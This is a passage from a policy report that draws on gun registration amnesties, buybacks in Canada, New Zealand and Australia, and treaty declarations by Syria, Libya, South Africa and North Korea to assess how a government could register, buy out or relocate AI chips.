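On 23 May 2023, eight days before the deadline, a federal appeals court blocked ATF from enforcing the rule against the plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits. Courts in Texas soon issued similar orders. The orders protected members of several national gun-rights groups, including the Second Amendment Foundation. The foundation said that about 20,000 people joined in little more than a week after its court victory. They may have seen membership as a cheap alternative to registration.

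In November 2023 a court suspended the rule nationwide. In June 2024 a judge in another case cancelled it and found all six of ATF's tests for classifying a braced pistol "impermissibly vague". In a separate case, an appeals court objected that ATF had not said how large a brace's rear surface had to be for the brace to count as something to fire from the shoulder. ATF now says it never actively enforced the rule and investigated nobody solely for having a braced pistol. In May 2026 it proposed formally repealing the rule.

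People who ignored the deadline therefore did better than those who met it. Applicants had to supply fingerprints and a photograph for a rule that was soon no longer in force. Many applications were still pending in late 2025, when ATF gave applicants until 10 November to withdraw them.

Connecticut's owners may have made a similar calculation. Some tried to register only at the end of the period, and Michael Lawlor, a state official, suggested that they had been "holding off" in case a court ruled on the law, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Connecticut gun owners scramble to register weapons*. Unlike the brace owners, they got no help from the courts before the deadline.

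This problem would probably be worse with chips. Chip makers and cloud companies can afford excellent lawyers, and their trade association could ask for an order protecting every member in the last week of the window. Three precautions would help:

- The legislature should create the register by statute. The courts rejected the brace rule because ATF had broken the law on how agencies make rules. A federal judge upheld New York's registration duty, which the state legislature had enacted, in December 2013.
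- The law should list the covered chips by model. ATF admitted that it would have been hard for many gun owners to tell whether the brace rule applied to them.
- The authority should promise to delete all declarations if a court strikes the law down. Companies that declared early would then be no worse off than those that waited for the ruling.

### Whether earlier records raise compliance

The American states provide little evidence that compliance improves when a government already has records of the owners, because their records mostly showed who was allowed to buy a gun. Illinois had a licence record for every lawful owner but still could not tell who should have filed an affidavit. In New Jersey, 15 of the people whom police charged with assault-weapon offences between 1990 and 1992 held valid state firearms cards or purchase permits. The state had approved them to buy guns but did not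 know that they had assault weapons.

Brazil's 2023 re-registration covered weapons that were already on official lists. With such a list, officials can contact the last known owner of any undeclared weapon, so that owner has less to gain from staying silent. The task was harder for Canada's long-gun register (1998 to 2012) and the register New Zealand has been building since 2023, because officials had to find ordinary rifles and shotguns that no earlier register listed.

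A re-registration can also look more successful than it is. Suppose a country has records of 100,000 chips, and smugglers have brought in another 50,000. If holders confirm 90,000 of the recorded chips and register none of the smuggled ones, the authority can report 90 per cent compliance, even though only 60 per cent of the country's chips are on the register. A first-time registration that found the same 90,000 chips would have a compliance rate of about 60 per cent if the authority had a good estimate of the total. The difference between the two rates would not show that the records had made people more honest.

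A chip authority could still use manufacturers' sales records to send each known buyer a form with its chips' serial numbers filled in, and ask the buyer to confirm that it has the chips or say where they went. This would put the first owner in much the same position as a Brazilian gun owner. It would do little about a dealer who bought smuggled chips for cash, because no list includes the dealer's name.

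### Why so few owners registered

People have blamed the low figures on inflated estimates, ignorance of the law, badly run systems, political refusal, fear of confiscation and weak enforcement. The evidence can partly separate the effect of inflated estimates from that of the other factors, but it cannot show how much each of the others contributed.

Inflated estimates explain some of the apparent failure, and they are the whole basis for the claim that only 0.6 per cent of braced pistols were registered. But even on the lowest estimate for Connecticut, owners applied to register fewer than half the guns. Some of the others may have left the state, since owners could sell or move them, but it seems unlikely that most did.

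Some people did not register because they did not know they had to. The CT Mirror (2014) reported complaints from gun-owner groups in Connecticut that many people had not heard of the requirement. The state responded by accepting late paperwork for 160 guns and 398 magazines, but this paperwork came from people who had tried to register, so the figures do not measure how many others never knew about the requirement.

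New Jersey provides weak evidence that ignorance of the law was not the main reason owners failed to come forward. If it had been, more of them should have come forward as they learned about the law. But the state police recorded 946 disabled or surrendered guns by January 1993 and only 961 by October 1997, according to the New Jersey Department of Law and Public Safety's *Attorney General's Report Concerning Assault Firearms 1997* (1998). These figures leave out guns surrendered to local police. Owners who learned about the law late had also already broken it, which may have discouraged them from coming forward. Ignorance of a chip registration rule would matter mainly among universities, small laboratories and buyers of second-hand servers.

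None of these figures includes people who tried to register and gave up, so it is hard to tell how much badly run systems reduced registration. The clearest problem was unsettled rules. According to Capitol News Illinois, the Illinois police were still planning public hearings after the duty to register had begun, and said they might refine the rules before making them permanent the following year. A chip authority could avoid this by finishing its rules before registration begins.

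Political refusal was sometimes open. On New Year's Day, just after the deadline, Darren Bailey, a former Illinois state senator, posted a video of himself firing several of the banned guns. In New York, Joseph Fuller told GBH that he saw no need to register his gun and that friends had told him not to bother. Critics of the New York law also called registration the first step towards confiscation. These statements show that some owners refuse on principle and others fear losing their guns, but not how common either motive is. Registration figures can't separate the two groups, because neither registers. A government could have done so by guaranteeing some owners compensation for any later confiscation and comparing their registration rate with that of other owners, but none of these programmes did.

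Refusal on principle is probably less of a problem for a chip register than for a firearms register, because a company that publicly refused to register its chips would alarm its investors, insurers and customers. Fear of later restrictions is a more serious obstacle, so a promise to compensate owners for any chips the state later seizes would encourage registration more than appeals to civic duty would.

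Weak enforcement was common to nearly all these programmes. In New Jersey, the attorney general's office told police to consult the county prosecutor before starting any investigation solely into an assault-weapon violation. According to Connecticut Public (2014), Lawlor said that Connecticut would not go looking for unregistered guns, that otherwise law-abiding people probably wouldn't get a felony conviction for a first offence, and that the state had not been aiming for a complete register. Lincoln Daily News reported that the Illinois police kept the online system open after the deadline because the law set no penalty for late affidavits, although people found with an unregistered gun could still face criminal charges. The Illinois arrangement resembles the permanent late option for chips, but without the rising fee to discourage waiting.

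These programmes therefore cannot show how many more people would have registered if they had expected the police to look for their guns. The tax amnesties suggest that enforcement matters, but a state that wants evidence from guns would need to find a programme that let owners keep them and also carried out serious inspections.

New Jersey's experience shows how police find unregistered weapons when they aren't looking for them. Del Tufo's staff reviewed 143 cases from the law's first two years. In 109, police had been investigating another crime, such as robbery or assault. Another 20 began with traffic stops, for reasons as minor as a cracked windscreen. In only three cases were police investigating weapons offences alone.

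Chips are much less likely to turn up in this way. People carry guns in cars and use them in robberies, but hidden servers stay in a building and are used over the internet. A chip authority that adopted New Jersey's policy of not searching would find far fewer violations than New Jersey did. In two of the New Jersey cases, though, police learned of the guns because someone told them. In one, the delivery company UPS complained to the police about an attempt to ship a gun. In the other, a man reported his guns stolen. His wife had removed them because she feared he would use them against her, and she told investigators where they were. Freight companies and people close to the holder could expose hidden chips too.

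### How companies differ from gun owners

A register of AI chips could reach a high compliance rate by persuading far fewer owners than any gun register would need to. ATF expected its brace rule to affect about 1.4 million gun owners, who had an average of about two of the guns each. Five companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If all five declared their chips, and so did the owners of a tenth of the remaining computing power, at least 73 per cent of the total would be declared. If the owners of half the remainder did so, the figure would be at least 85 per cent.

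Most holders are small, so the share of computing power declared could be high even if many holders did not declare. The authority should therefore report compliance both by computing power and by holder. It will not know exactly how many holders there are, but it could at least publish how many declared in each size group, as long as no group is so small that readers can work out what one company owns.

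Registration also costs a company less, relative to the value of what it owns, than it costs a gun owner. ATF estimates that the time, fingerprints, photograph and travel for a federal application to transfer and register a gun cost a buyer about $165. That would be more than a quarter of the value of the $600 gun that a Connecticut owner named Cramer described to Connecticut Public. In the worked example for chips, reporting costs $200,000 on a holding worth $20 million, or 1 per cent. Inconvenience may therefore explain some of the low gun registration figures without being a serious obstacle for a cloud company.

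Cramer's own reason to register was that he couldn't legally take an unregistered gun out of the house to shoot it. He called such a gun a "toy sitting in the closet doing nothing". A hidden chip can still be useful, because it can run in a locked room for a customer who never sees it. But it needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, while a gun in a closet needs almost nothing from anyone.

Companies also have to account for what they own. A cloud company lists its servers as assets, insures them and deducts their falling value from its taxable profits. A gun owner can stay off a register by saying nothing, but a company hiding its servers would have to risk a mismatch with these records or falsify them too, which is another crime and requires the help of more people.

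Ordinary audits would not be enough, because an auditor checks whether the servers exist and the company's accounts describe them properly, not whether someone exported the chips illegally in 2025 or whether their serial numbers are on a government list. The law could require auditors of large holders to compare the company's asset list with the register each year. This would cost little where a company already keeps good records, and an auditor who signed a false report would risk losing the right to practise.

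A dealer with 64 smuggled chips has no such auditor and may not keep honest books. He also needs few suppliers and employees, so he can hide about as easily as a gun owner. The low gun registration figures are a poor guide to what the large cloud companies would do, but they are a reasonable warning about dealers like him, especially if the authority announces that it won't look for them.

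## Firearms amnesties that required owners to give up their weapons

The American programmes let owners keep the guns they declared. Canada, New Zealand and Australia have asked owners to give up newly restricted guns and offered to pay for them. Their experience is a better guide to a policy that would take chips from their holders or move them to a place the state can monitor.

### What payment can change

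In the worked example, a smuggler would give up $20 million of chips only in return for full forgiveness and about $9.3 million. A lawful holder of the same chips would want at least $10.8 million, about 54 per cent of their value, because it would have no past breach to answer for if inspectors found the chips.

Paying the market price would therefore satisfy both holders unless they value what they own above its price. A cloud company, for example, would lose its chips and also the contracts that depend on them. Payment also does little to persuade a gun owner who refuses on principle, expects a court to overturn the ban or doubts that the money will arrive. However, a gun dealer whose stock nobody may legally buy has good reason to accept almost any offer.

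### Canada's bans and its late offer of payment

Canada banned about 1,500 makes and models of what the government calls assault-style firearms on 1 May 2020. It banned another 324 in December 2024 and 179 in March 2025, and the total passed 2,500 as officials identified more variants. Owners had to have the guns deactivated, hand them to the police or export them. An amnesty order protected them from prosecution in the meantime.

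That amnesty was due to end on 30 April 2022. The government extended it to October 2023, then October 2025, then October 2026, according to Western Standard's *Less than half of banned ‘assault style’ firearms declared*. The last extension, in the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending Certain Orders Made Under the Criminal Code* (2025), also let individuals take their guns to mobile units that could destroy them on the spot. For the previous five years, individuals who wanted to hand in a gun had to deliver it to a police officer.

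The Government of Canada (2025) tested its payment scheme for individuals in Cape Breton, Nova Scotia. It planned to collect 200 guns in about six weeks but collected 25. The government's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program Pilot* reports that owners had too little time to respond, parts of the website were confusing, and instructions needed to be clearer and arrive sooner. Officials fixed the website and planned a longer declaration period. They did not discuss whether owners had stayed away because they didn't want to take part, which a better website would not change.

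Individuals could declare their guns under the national scheme from 19 January to 31 March 2026. By the end, 37,869 owners had declared more than 67,000 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026). The total rose to 68,793 by June as officials finished cases that owners had opened before the deadline.

### How many banned guns there were

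The government later told Parliament that individuals had held an estimated 166,555 banned guns before the programme began, which puts the compliance rate at 41 per cent. News reports had compared the 67,000 declared guns with an expected 136,000, which suggests a rate of about half, but 136,000 is the number of guns that officials had budgeted for, at a cost of almost C$250 million (CFJC Today, *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short*, 2026).

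The larger figure is also an estimate rather than a count of banned guns. According to the Government of Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024), about 110,000 of the guns covered by the 2020 ban alone were of types that owners already had to register. To estimate the rest, officials started from records dating from 2012, the year Canada closed its long-gun register, and added 25 per cent for market growth, which gave about 40,000. The industry's estimate for the rest was about ten times as high. Giswold and Stanton (2021), in *Cost Estimate of the Firearm Buy-Back Program*, a report for Parliament's budget watchdog, could not fully reconcile the two estimates, so they used both the government's total of 150,000 and the industry's 518,000.

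Claims from businesses suggest that the government's estimate was too low. The government told Parliament that there were about 180,000 banned guns in total, which leaves about 13,400 for businesses. But Juno News' *Liberal gun 'buyback' hits roadblock* reports that businesses had claimed 74,073 by June 2026, more than five times as many. If officials also underestimated how many guns individuals held, the compliance rate for individuals was below 41 per cent. Using the industry's total, minus the guns that businesses claimed, the rate would be about 15 per cent. That may be too low, because the industry counted imports, and some of those guns will have since broken or left the country.

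Adding the two groups together makes the programme look more successful than it was. In June the government announced a combined total of over 142,000 guns, 79 per cent of 180,000. The percentage is high mainly because businesses had many more guns than officials expected. A chip authority that receives far more declarations than expected from one kind of holder should raise its estimate of the existing stock before calculating a compliance rate.

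Businesses had good reason to come forward because they could no longer sell the guns. For guns banned in 2020, the government also tried to match what businesses had paid and added C$250 per gun for handling and storage, according to an official answer published by openparliament.ca. Private owners might still want to keep their banned guns, even though they could no longer take them to the range.

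### Provinces that refused to help

Quebec supported the programme, but Alberta, Saskatchewan, Manitoba, Ontario and Newfoundland and Labrador did not. Alberta and Saskatchewan also passed laws that obstructed it. The table compares each province's share of the registered guns in the 2020 ban with its share of the guns that individuals declared in 2026. The first share comes from Giswold and Stanton, and the second is calculated from the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026).

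| Province | Share of registered guns | Share of guns declared | Provincial government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 41% | 41% | Declined to take part |
| Alberta | 20% | 11% | Passed a law against it |
| British Columbia | 18% | 23% | Took federal money to coordinate it |
| Quebec | 8% | 14% | Supported it |
| Saskatchewan | 4% | 2% | Passed a law against it |

Owners in Alberta and Saskatchewan declared about half as many guns as their share of the registered guns would suggest, whereas owners in Quebec declared nearly twice as many. In Ontario, the provincial government's refusal seems to have made little difference. The comparison is rough because the declarations also include unregistered types of gun and guns covered by the later bans, and because owners' politics may explain both their choices and their governments'. Still, it is consistent with active obstruction reducing declarations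 more than a refusal to help does.

The obstruction also affected owners who declared their guns. PolySeSouvient (2026), a group that campaigns for gun control, says that laws in Alberta and Saskatchewan left about 8,600 declared guns uncollected. According to Gunn Reid, in *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected*, five provincial and local bodies elsewhere agreed to collect guns, but will take a total of at most 12,836. That is about a fifth of the guns declared outside those two provinces. Quebec agreed to take 10,008 of the 12,836, enough for every gun its residents had declared by the deadline. Federal police and mobile units would have to collect most of the rest.

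The government has not said how many guns it has collected from individuals. In November 2026 it told Parliament that it would publish results when the programme concluded. PolySeSouvient says that the programme ended in October, but federal funding for British Columbia's part of it runs until March 2027. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* makes a rough estimate possible. Rebel News is hostile to the programme, but it took the figure from the government's spending records. At about C$1,800 per gun, the average in both the budget and the first round for businesses, C$58.4 million would pay for roughly 32,000 guns, a little under half of those declared. The government may have collected more since the end of September, when officials recorded the payments.

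### One deadline for payment and another for prosecution

The offer of payment to individuals closed on time, but the government extended the amnesty. On 19 March 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban. In June the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending Certain Orders Declaring an Amnesty Period* (2026) moved the end of the amnesty to 90 days after the last of four related appeals is over. The government expects the ruling in 2027. It did not reopen the payment scheme, so owners who hadn't declared their firearms can't be paid, though the amnesty still protects them from prosecution.

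An owner who values his gun at C$2,500 and will obey the law if the ban survives could have sold the gun to the government for C$1,800. By waiting, he keeps the gun if the court strikes down the ban, but otherwise gives it up for nothing. Waiting is worthwhile only if he thinks the court is more than 72 per cent likely to strike down the ban. Two lower courts had already upheld it, so the offer should have persuaded most owners like him. It would have been less persuasive to an owner who was prepared to keep his gun illegally.

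Many owners responded to the payment deadline. They had declared more than 51,000 guns by 23 March, according to CFJC Today's *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (2026). They declared about 16,000 more in the next eight days, even though the Supreme Court had just agreed to hear the challenge. By then, the government had extended the amnesty three times. A government could also set separate deadlines for chips, so that if a court case forces it to delay prosecutions, it can still end its offer to buy chips on the original date.

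But Canada also partly relaxed its payment deadline. The scheme for businesses closed in April 2025, then reopened in 2026, mainly to cover the newer bans. It also accepted guns banned in 2020, so businesses that had missed the first round got another chance. Individuals who missed their own deadline may hope for another chance too.

When Canada's amnesty ends, the firearms registrar will write to licence holders who still have banned guns that they once had to register. If they do nothing, the registrar will pass their details to local police. The government has no such list for banned guns that never had to be registered, so their owners are harder to pursue. A wary chip holder could cite this as evidence that a register may later help the state take the items registered, though Canada did offer to pay owners.

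### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand moved much faster. Parliament banned certain guns in April 2019, and the police bought them between June and December. An outside firm drew up a price list, and owners received 95 per cent of the listed price for a new or nearly new gun, 70 per cent for a used one and 25 per cent for one in poor condition. An owner who disagreed with the assessment could appeal to a judge.

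Giswold and Stanton reported that owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns by February 2020. The government expected to pay about NZ$120 million in compensation, less than the NZ$150 million it had budgeted, but its estimate of administrative costs had almost doubled to NZ$35 million.

According to Giswold and Stanton, New Zealand's Auditor-General could not work out what share of the banned guns had been handed in, because the number of banned guns in the country was too uncertain. The Fraser Institute's *Trudeau government ‘buy back’ firearms plan may cost up to $6.7 billion* nevertheless put the share at between a quarter and a third, which would mean the country had about 184,000 to 245,000 banned guns. The Fraser Institute is a think tank critical of buybacks, and its range is an estimate rather than a measured result.

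Australia's current buyback follows the December 2025 attack on a Hanukkah festival at Bondi Beach, in which two gunmen killed 15 people. One of them legally owned six guns. New South Wales decided to limit recreational hunters to four guns each, and farmers and sport shooters to ten. Its buyback opened on 2 November 2026 and is Australia's largest since the one that followed the 1996 Port Arthur massacre, according to Orange City Life's *Buyback bookings*.

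New South Wales has a big advantage over Canada and New Zealand because its register already lists more than a million guns. Officials can tell which owners are over the limit and contact them directly. They expect about 18 per cent of licence holders to be eligible and say these owners could return up to 274,000 guns. Owners can't easily hide listed guns, so the main effect of payment is to make the limits more acceptable.

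The rules are still unsettled, however. UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales* reports that existing owners do not yet have to give up anything, and that the opposition has promised to abolish the limits for farmers and sport shooters if it wins the next election. The state now pays A$450 to A$1,000 per gun and plans to pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable items in 2027, which gives owners of expensive rifles good reason to wait. Even so, owners had booked all the available appointments at the first six police stations when the scheme opened.

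The Australian Capital Territory joined the scheme, but Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory declined. Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, argued that it punished "good people", according to Orange City Life's *Buyback looms as premier backs 'good people' with guns*.

### What differed between the programmes

| | Canada, individuals | New Zealand | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
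| Price | About C$1,800 on average in the budget | 25–95% of a listed price | A$450–1,000, with higher prices planned |
| Wait between ban and offer | Nearly six years for the first guns banned | About two months | None, as the limits don't yet bind existing owners |
| Time to respond | Ten weeks | About six months | Twelve months |
| Earlier records | Most guns in the 2020 ban, by the official estimate | Not enough to estimate the total | More than a million registered guns |
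| Result | 68,793 declared | 61,332 handed in or modified | Too early to tell |

New Zealanders handed in or modified nearly as many guns as individual Canadians declared, although Canada has about eight times as many people. The two bans covered different guns, so this doesn't prove that New Zealand's method was better. But gun owners there had less time to organise against the ban and less reason to think the government would keep moving the deadline.

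Price alone doesn't explain Canada's result, since many businesses came forward for similar payments. It is unclear how much speed, political agreement and belief in the deadline each mattered, because Canada did poorly on all three. A chip authority can still act on them all. It should settle the price and the collection arrangements before it announces a ban, and begin buying within weeks.

### Buying out, recalling or moving chips

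Giswold and Stanton estimated the cost of Canada's buyback by multiplying the number of guns by their price and by the share that owners would hand in. The same method works for chips. In the hypothetical country with 150,000 H100-equivalents, the best estimate was that 30,000 remained undeclared. At $31,000 each, buying all of them would cost $930 million. If holders sold only half, the cost would be $465 million and 15,000 chips would stay hidden. But the undeclared number could be as high as 52,000, and buying that many would cost $1.6 billion.

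The government could offer less than the full price. In the worked case, about $16,900 per chip would be enough for both the smuggler and the lawful holder, as long as the smuggler also received full forgiveness. The government could instead recall the chips, fit them with monitoring devices and return them, or require holders to move them to an approved site. The table assumes that a chip earns about $15,600 a year, as in the example of the smuggler who waits for another amnesty, and that the government pays for the income lost while the chip is out of use.

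| Policy | Payment per chip | Cost for 30,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Buyout at full price | $31,000 | $930 million |
| Buyout at the lowest price both holders would accept | $16,900 | $507 million |
| Recall for three months | $3,900 | $117 million |
| Move that takes one month | $1,300 | $39 million |

The last two figures leave out transport, the monitoring devices and rent at the new site. Collecting chips should be cheap compared with buying them. Canada budgeted about C$494 million for everything except compensation, or about C$3,600 for each of the 136,000 guns it expected to pay for. That is twice the average price of a gun, but at most 12 per cent of the price of an H100.

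A government could also recover some of the cost of a chip buyout. Canada destroys the guns it buys, but a government could put used H100s in a public research centre or sell them to registered companies. If a foreign export law still applied to smuggled chips, the government would need permission first. It could also store the chips until any court challenge was over and return them if the buyout law was struck down, although they would have lost value by then.

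The price offered for chips should fall while the offer is open. Canada could base its payments to businesses on 2020 prices because a rifle doesn't become obsolete in six years. Chips that lose 30 per cent of their value each year lose about 3 per cent each month. If the government fixed the price at the start of a twelve-month offer, holders would keep using their chips until the last week and then sell them for more than they were worth.

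The government also has to guarantee payment. The Government of Canada (2026) warned owners that it would process declarations mainly on a first-come, first-served basis, subject to the funds available. It could promise everyone payment only after the deadline, when it knew how many owners had declared. Such a warning would scare off smugglers, who would have to confess before they knew whether they would be paid. A chip authority should either promise to buy every eligible chip or, if the money runs out, let holders withdraw their declarations and forbid officials to use what they learned from them.

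Buying all the world's AI chips would cost about $620 billion, based on an estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents. Paying full price for its chips would not compensate a company like Google for losing its AI business. If a treaty needs control over the largest clusters, moving them or installing monitors in place is more realistic than buying them.

Holders keep their chips if they only have to move them, but they may fear that seizure will follow. A government can seize chips much more easily once they are in a building it supervises. In the worked case, the lawful holder would rather hide its chips than move them if it thought the chance of losing them all without payment was above about 42 per cent. The agreement to compensate holders for later seizures therefore matters even more in a relocation programme than in a register, and the government should sign it before holders move any chips.

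## Governments declaring their own weapons stocks

A government that hides chips is harder to deal with than a company that does, because it controls the police who would search for them and the records that would reveal them. It can classify a purchase, order a supplier to keep quiet and turn foreign inspectors away. An amnesty under national law doesn't help, because other countries can still impose sanctions on a government that pardons itself.

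When a government declares its own weapons stocks, only other countries can decide how much to forgive. They also have to judge whether the declaration is true, usually with much less access than a national authority would have. Governments have made declarations like this under chemical and nuclear treaties for decades, and several have left things out.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

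The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material under the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, checks whether everything in a declaration is true (correctness) and whether anything that should be in it is missing (completeness). Suppose a government declares 50,000 chips at a base, and inspectors count 50,000 there. If the government has another 20,000 undeclared chips in a tunnel, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

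Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct by visiting the sites it lists. Checking whether it is complete is much harder, because undeclared stocks could be anywhere else. Finding one hidden site shows that the declaration is incomplete, but searching any number of empty buildings can't rule out a hidden site elsewhere. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, count this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. The IAEA concentrated on declared material until 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme pushed it to look for what governments had left out.

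### What the Chemical Weapons Convention asks for

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. Within 30 days after the Convention takes effect for a country, that country must declare whether it has chemical weapons. If it has, it must declare their exact locations and quantities, and provide a detailed inventory and a general plan for destroying them. It must also declare any factory that has made them since the start of 1946, even if the factory has closed. A chip treaty could similarly require governments to declare chips they have sold or scrapped, which would help other countries reconcile each government's register with old sales records.

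Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, then visit the declared sites and check the inventory. A member that suspects another of having an undeclared site can demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. This rule is much stronger than the draft superintelligence treaty's, which would let the United States or China block a visit alone. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so the stronger rule has done little to test whether declarations are complete.

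The Convention has no fixed penalty for a late or corrected declaration. In practice, the OPCW accepts the correction and inspects whatever has been added. If members suspect deliberate concealment, the Council can ask the country to fix the problem by a deadline, and the full membership can later suspend some of the country's rights.

### Albania and Libya

Albania was one of the Chemical Weapons Convention's first members in 1997 and declared no chemical weapons. In 2003 it reported about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, which its former communist government had left in a bunker in the hills. Other members treated the stockpile as newly discovered and did not punish Albania. The United States paid to destroy it, and in 2007 Albania became the first country to finish destroying a declared stockpile.

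Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, after Muammar Gaddafi agreed with the United States and Britain to give up his unconventional weapons. It declared more than 20 tonnes of mustard agent, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions. But after rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had not declared. Inspectors confirmed the find, and foreign governments again helped destroy the weapons.

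In both countries, the government that declared the weapons had not acquired or hidden them, so it had little reason to defend the earlier concealment and other countries had little reason to punish it.

### Syria's declaration of 2013

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013 to ward off air strikes, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). A few weeks earlier, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin had reportedly killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It also disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics.

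Foreign governments removed Syria's declared chemicals in 2014 and destroyed them, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. As Al-Bab pointed out, the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, but some people on social media took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

The OPCW soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. Inspectors took a sample at a site in Barzah and found a chemical that could have come from the breakdown of one of the Convention's most tightly controlled substances. Two years later, Syria had still not explained it properly, according to Al-Bab (2020). In late 2020, samples from several large containers revealed a chemical warfare agent that Syria had never declared producing, according to Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria chemical weapons*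 (2021).

Syria responded to such discoveries by amending its declaration. Al-Bab (2021) reported 17 amendments by September 2021, and Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) counted 20 before Assad fell. The amendments disclosed only some of what Syria had left out. Because Syria faced almost no consequences for amending its declaration, it could wait to see what inspectors found and then admit to roughly that much.

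In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare all its remaining weapons, identify the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017 and settle every open question about its declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the members suspended several of its rights, including its vote. Syria still didn't comply, probably because Assad valued his remaining weapons much more than a vote at the OPCW.

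### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors back in. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 locations, besides the 26 that Syria had declared, may have been involved in chemical weapons work. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that by late May inspectors had visited more than 20 places and found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Some were the same types used in the 2013 Ghouta attack and in 2017 attacks on two other towns, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026).

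In the FCDO statement *The United Kingdom remains steadfast in our commitment to the complete elimination*, Britain told the UN Security Council that the discovery of the bombs proved "unequivocally" that Assad had lied when he claimed to have no active programme after 2014. This is probably right, but the bombs alone don't prove it, because they could have been in storage since before 2014. Syrian forces' use of sarin in 2017 is better evidence.

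In June 2026 Syria's new government corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. In August it destroyed 42 bombs under OPCW supervision, the first verified destruction of chemical munitions from Syria since 2014. Its foreign minister says it has also handed over more than 100,000 documents, as reported in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Inspectors need time to use them. In March, when they had about 50,000 pages, the OPCW noted that staff had to register and analyse each document individually.

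A willing government can still fail to produce a complete declaration. In Syria, Assad's officials hid or destroyed some records, and landmines make some sites dangerous. In January 2026 inspectors went to the Aleppo area, where 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location Syria had reported to them. The Syrian army is investigating the disappearance. Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Military Times that former officials could profit by selling hidden materials to armed groups. A chip treaty would face the same danger after a coup or civil war, and chips are much easier to sell than sarin.

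The OPCW's members originally said that Syria would regain its rights only after meeting all the demands of 2020. In November 2025 they let the Council decide instead, taking account of "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. As of late May 2026 Syria had completed none of the demands, and 19 of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised since 2014 were still open. The Council nevertheless restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July, as Eyon (2026) reported in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*. The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

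This looks like the commitment problem that weakens repeated amnesties, since the members relaxed a condition once doing so became useful. But a government now hiding weapons can't assume it would get the same treatment. The members were lenient only after the people responsible had lost power, so this precedent offers little reassurance to a ruler who wants to stay in power.

### South Africa's uranium and North Korea's plutonium

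Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over chemical ones, because producing nuclear material leaves physical evidence that they can compare with a country's records.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It declared its nuclear material that year but did not say publicly that some of it had come from bombs until March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament. The government had destroyed the weapon designs but kept the operating records of its enrichment plant, which it gave to inspectors along with wide access to its sites.

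The inspectors wanted to know whether South Africa had made more weapons-grade uranium than it declared. Natural uranium contains about 0.71 per cent uranium-235, the kind that bombs need. An enrichment plant splits it into a small amount of product with a lot of uranium-235 and a large amount of waste with little. None of the uranium-235 disappears, so the quantity of product is

*P* = *F*(*f* − *w*) / (*e* − *w*),

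where *F* is the quantity of natural uranium that went in, and *f*, *w* and *e* are the shares of uranium-235 in the natural uranium, the waste and the product.

A plant that takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium and makes product that is 90 per cent uranium-235 will produce about 346 kilograms if its waste contains 0.40 per cent uranium-235, and about 335 kilograms if the waste contains 0.41 per cent. Inspectors can measure the waste, so a government that has hidden 100 kilograms of product has to falsify the plant's records and explain why the waste doesn't match them. South Africa's figures did not balance at first, but after more work the IAEA concluded that they were consistent with what the country had declared.

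North Korea's declaration of 1992 failed a test of this sort. It reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, on one occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples from its equipment and waste and worked out when the separation had happened. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about

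2^(*t*/14.3) − 1,

which is 5 per cent after one year and 16 per cent after three. Material from a single separation should all appear to be the same age. North Korea's samples pointed to several separations over a period of years, and the plutonium did not match the waste that should have come from it.

The samples could show that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but not how much plutonium it had. To find out the amount, inspectors wanted to examine two sites where they suspected it had stored waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council the next month.

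### Whether chips leave a comparable trace

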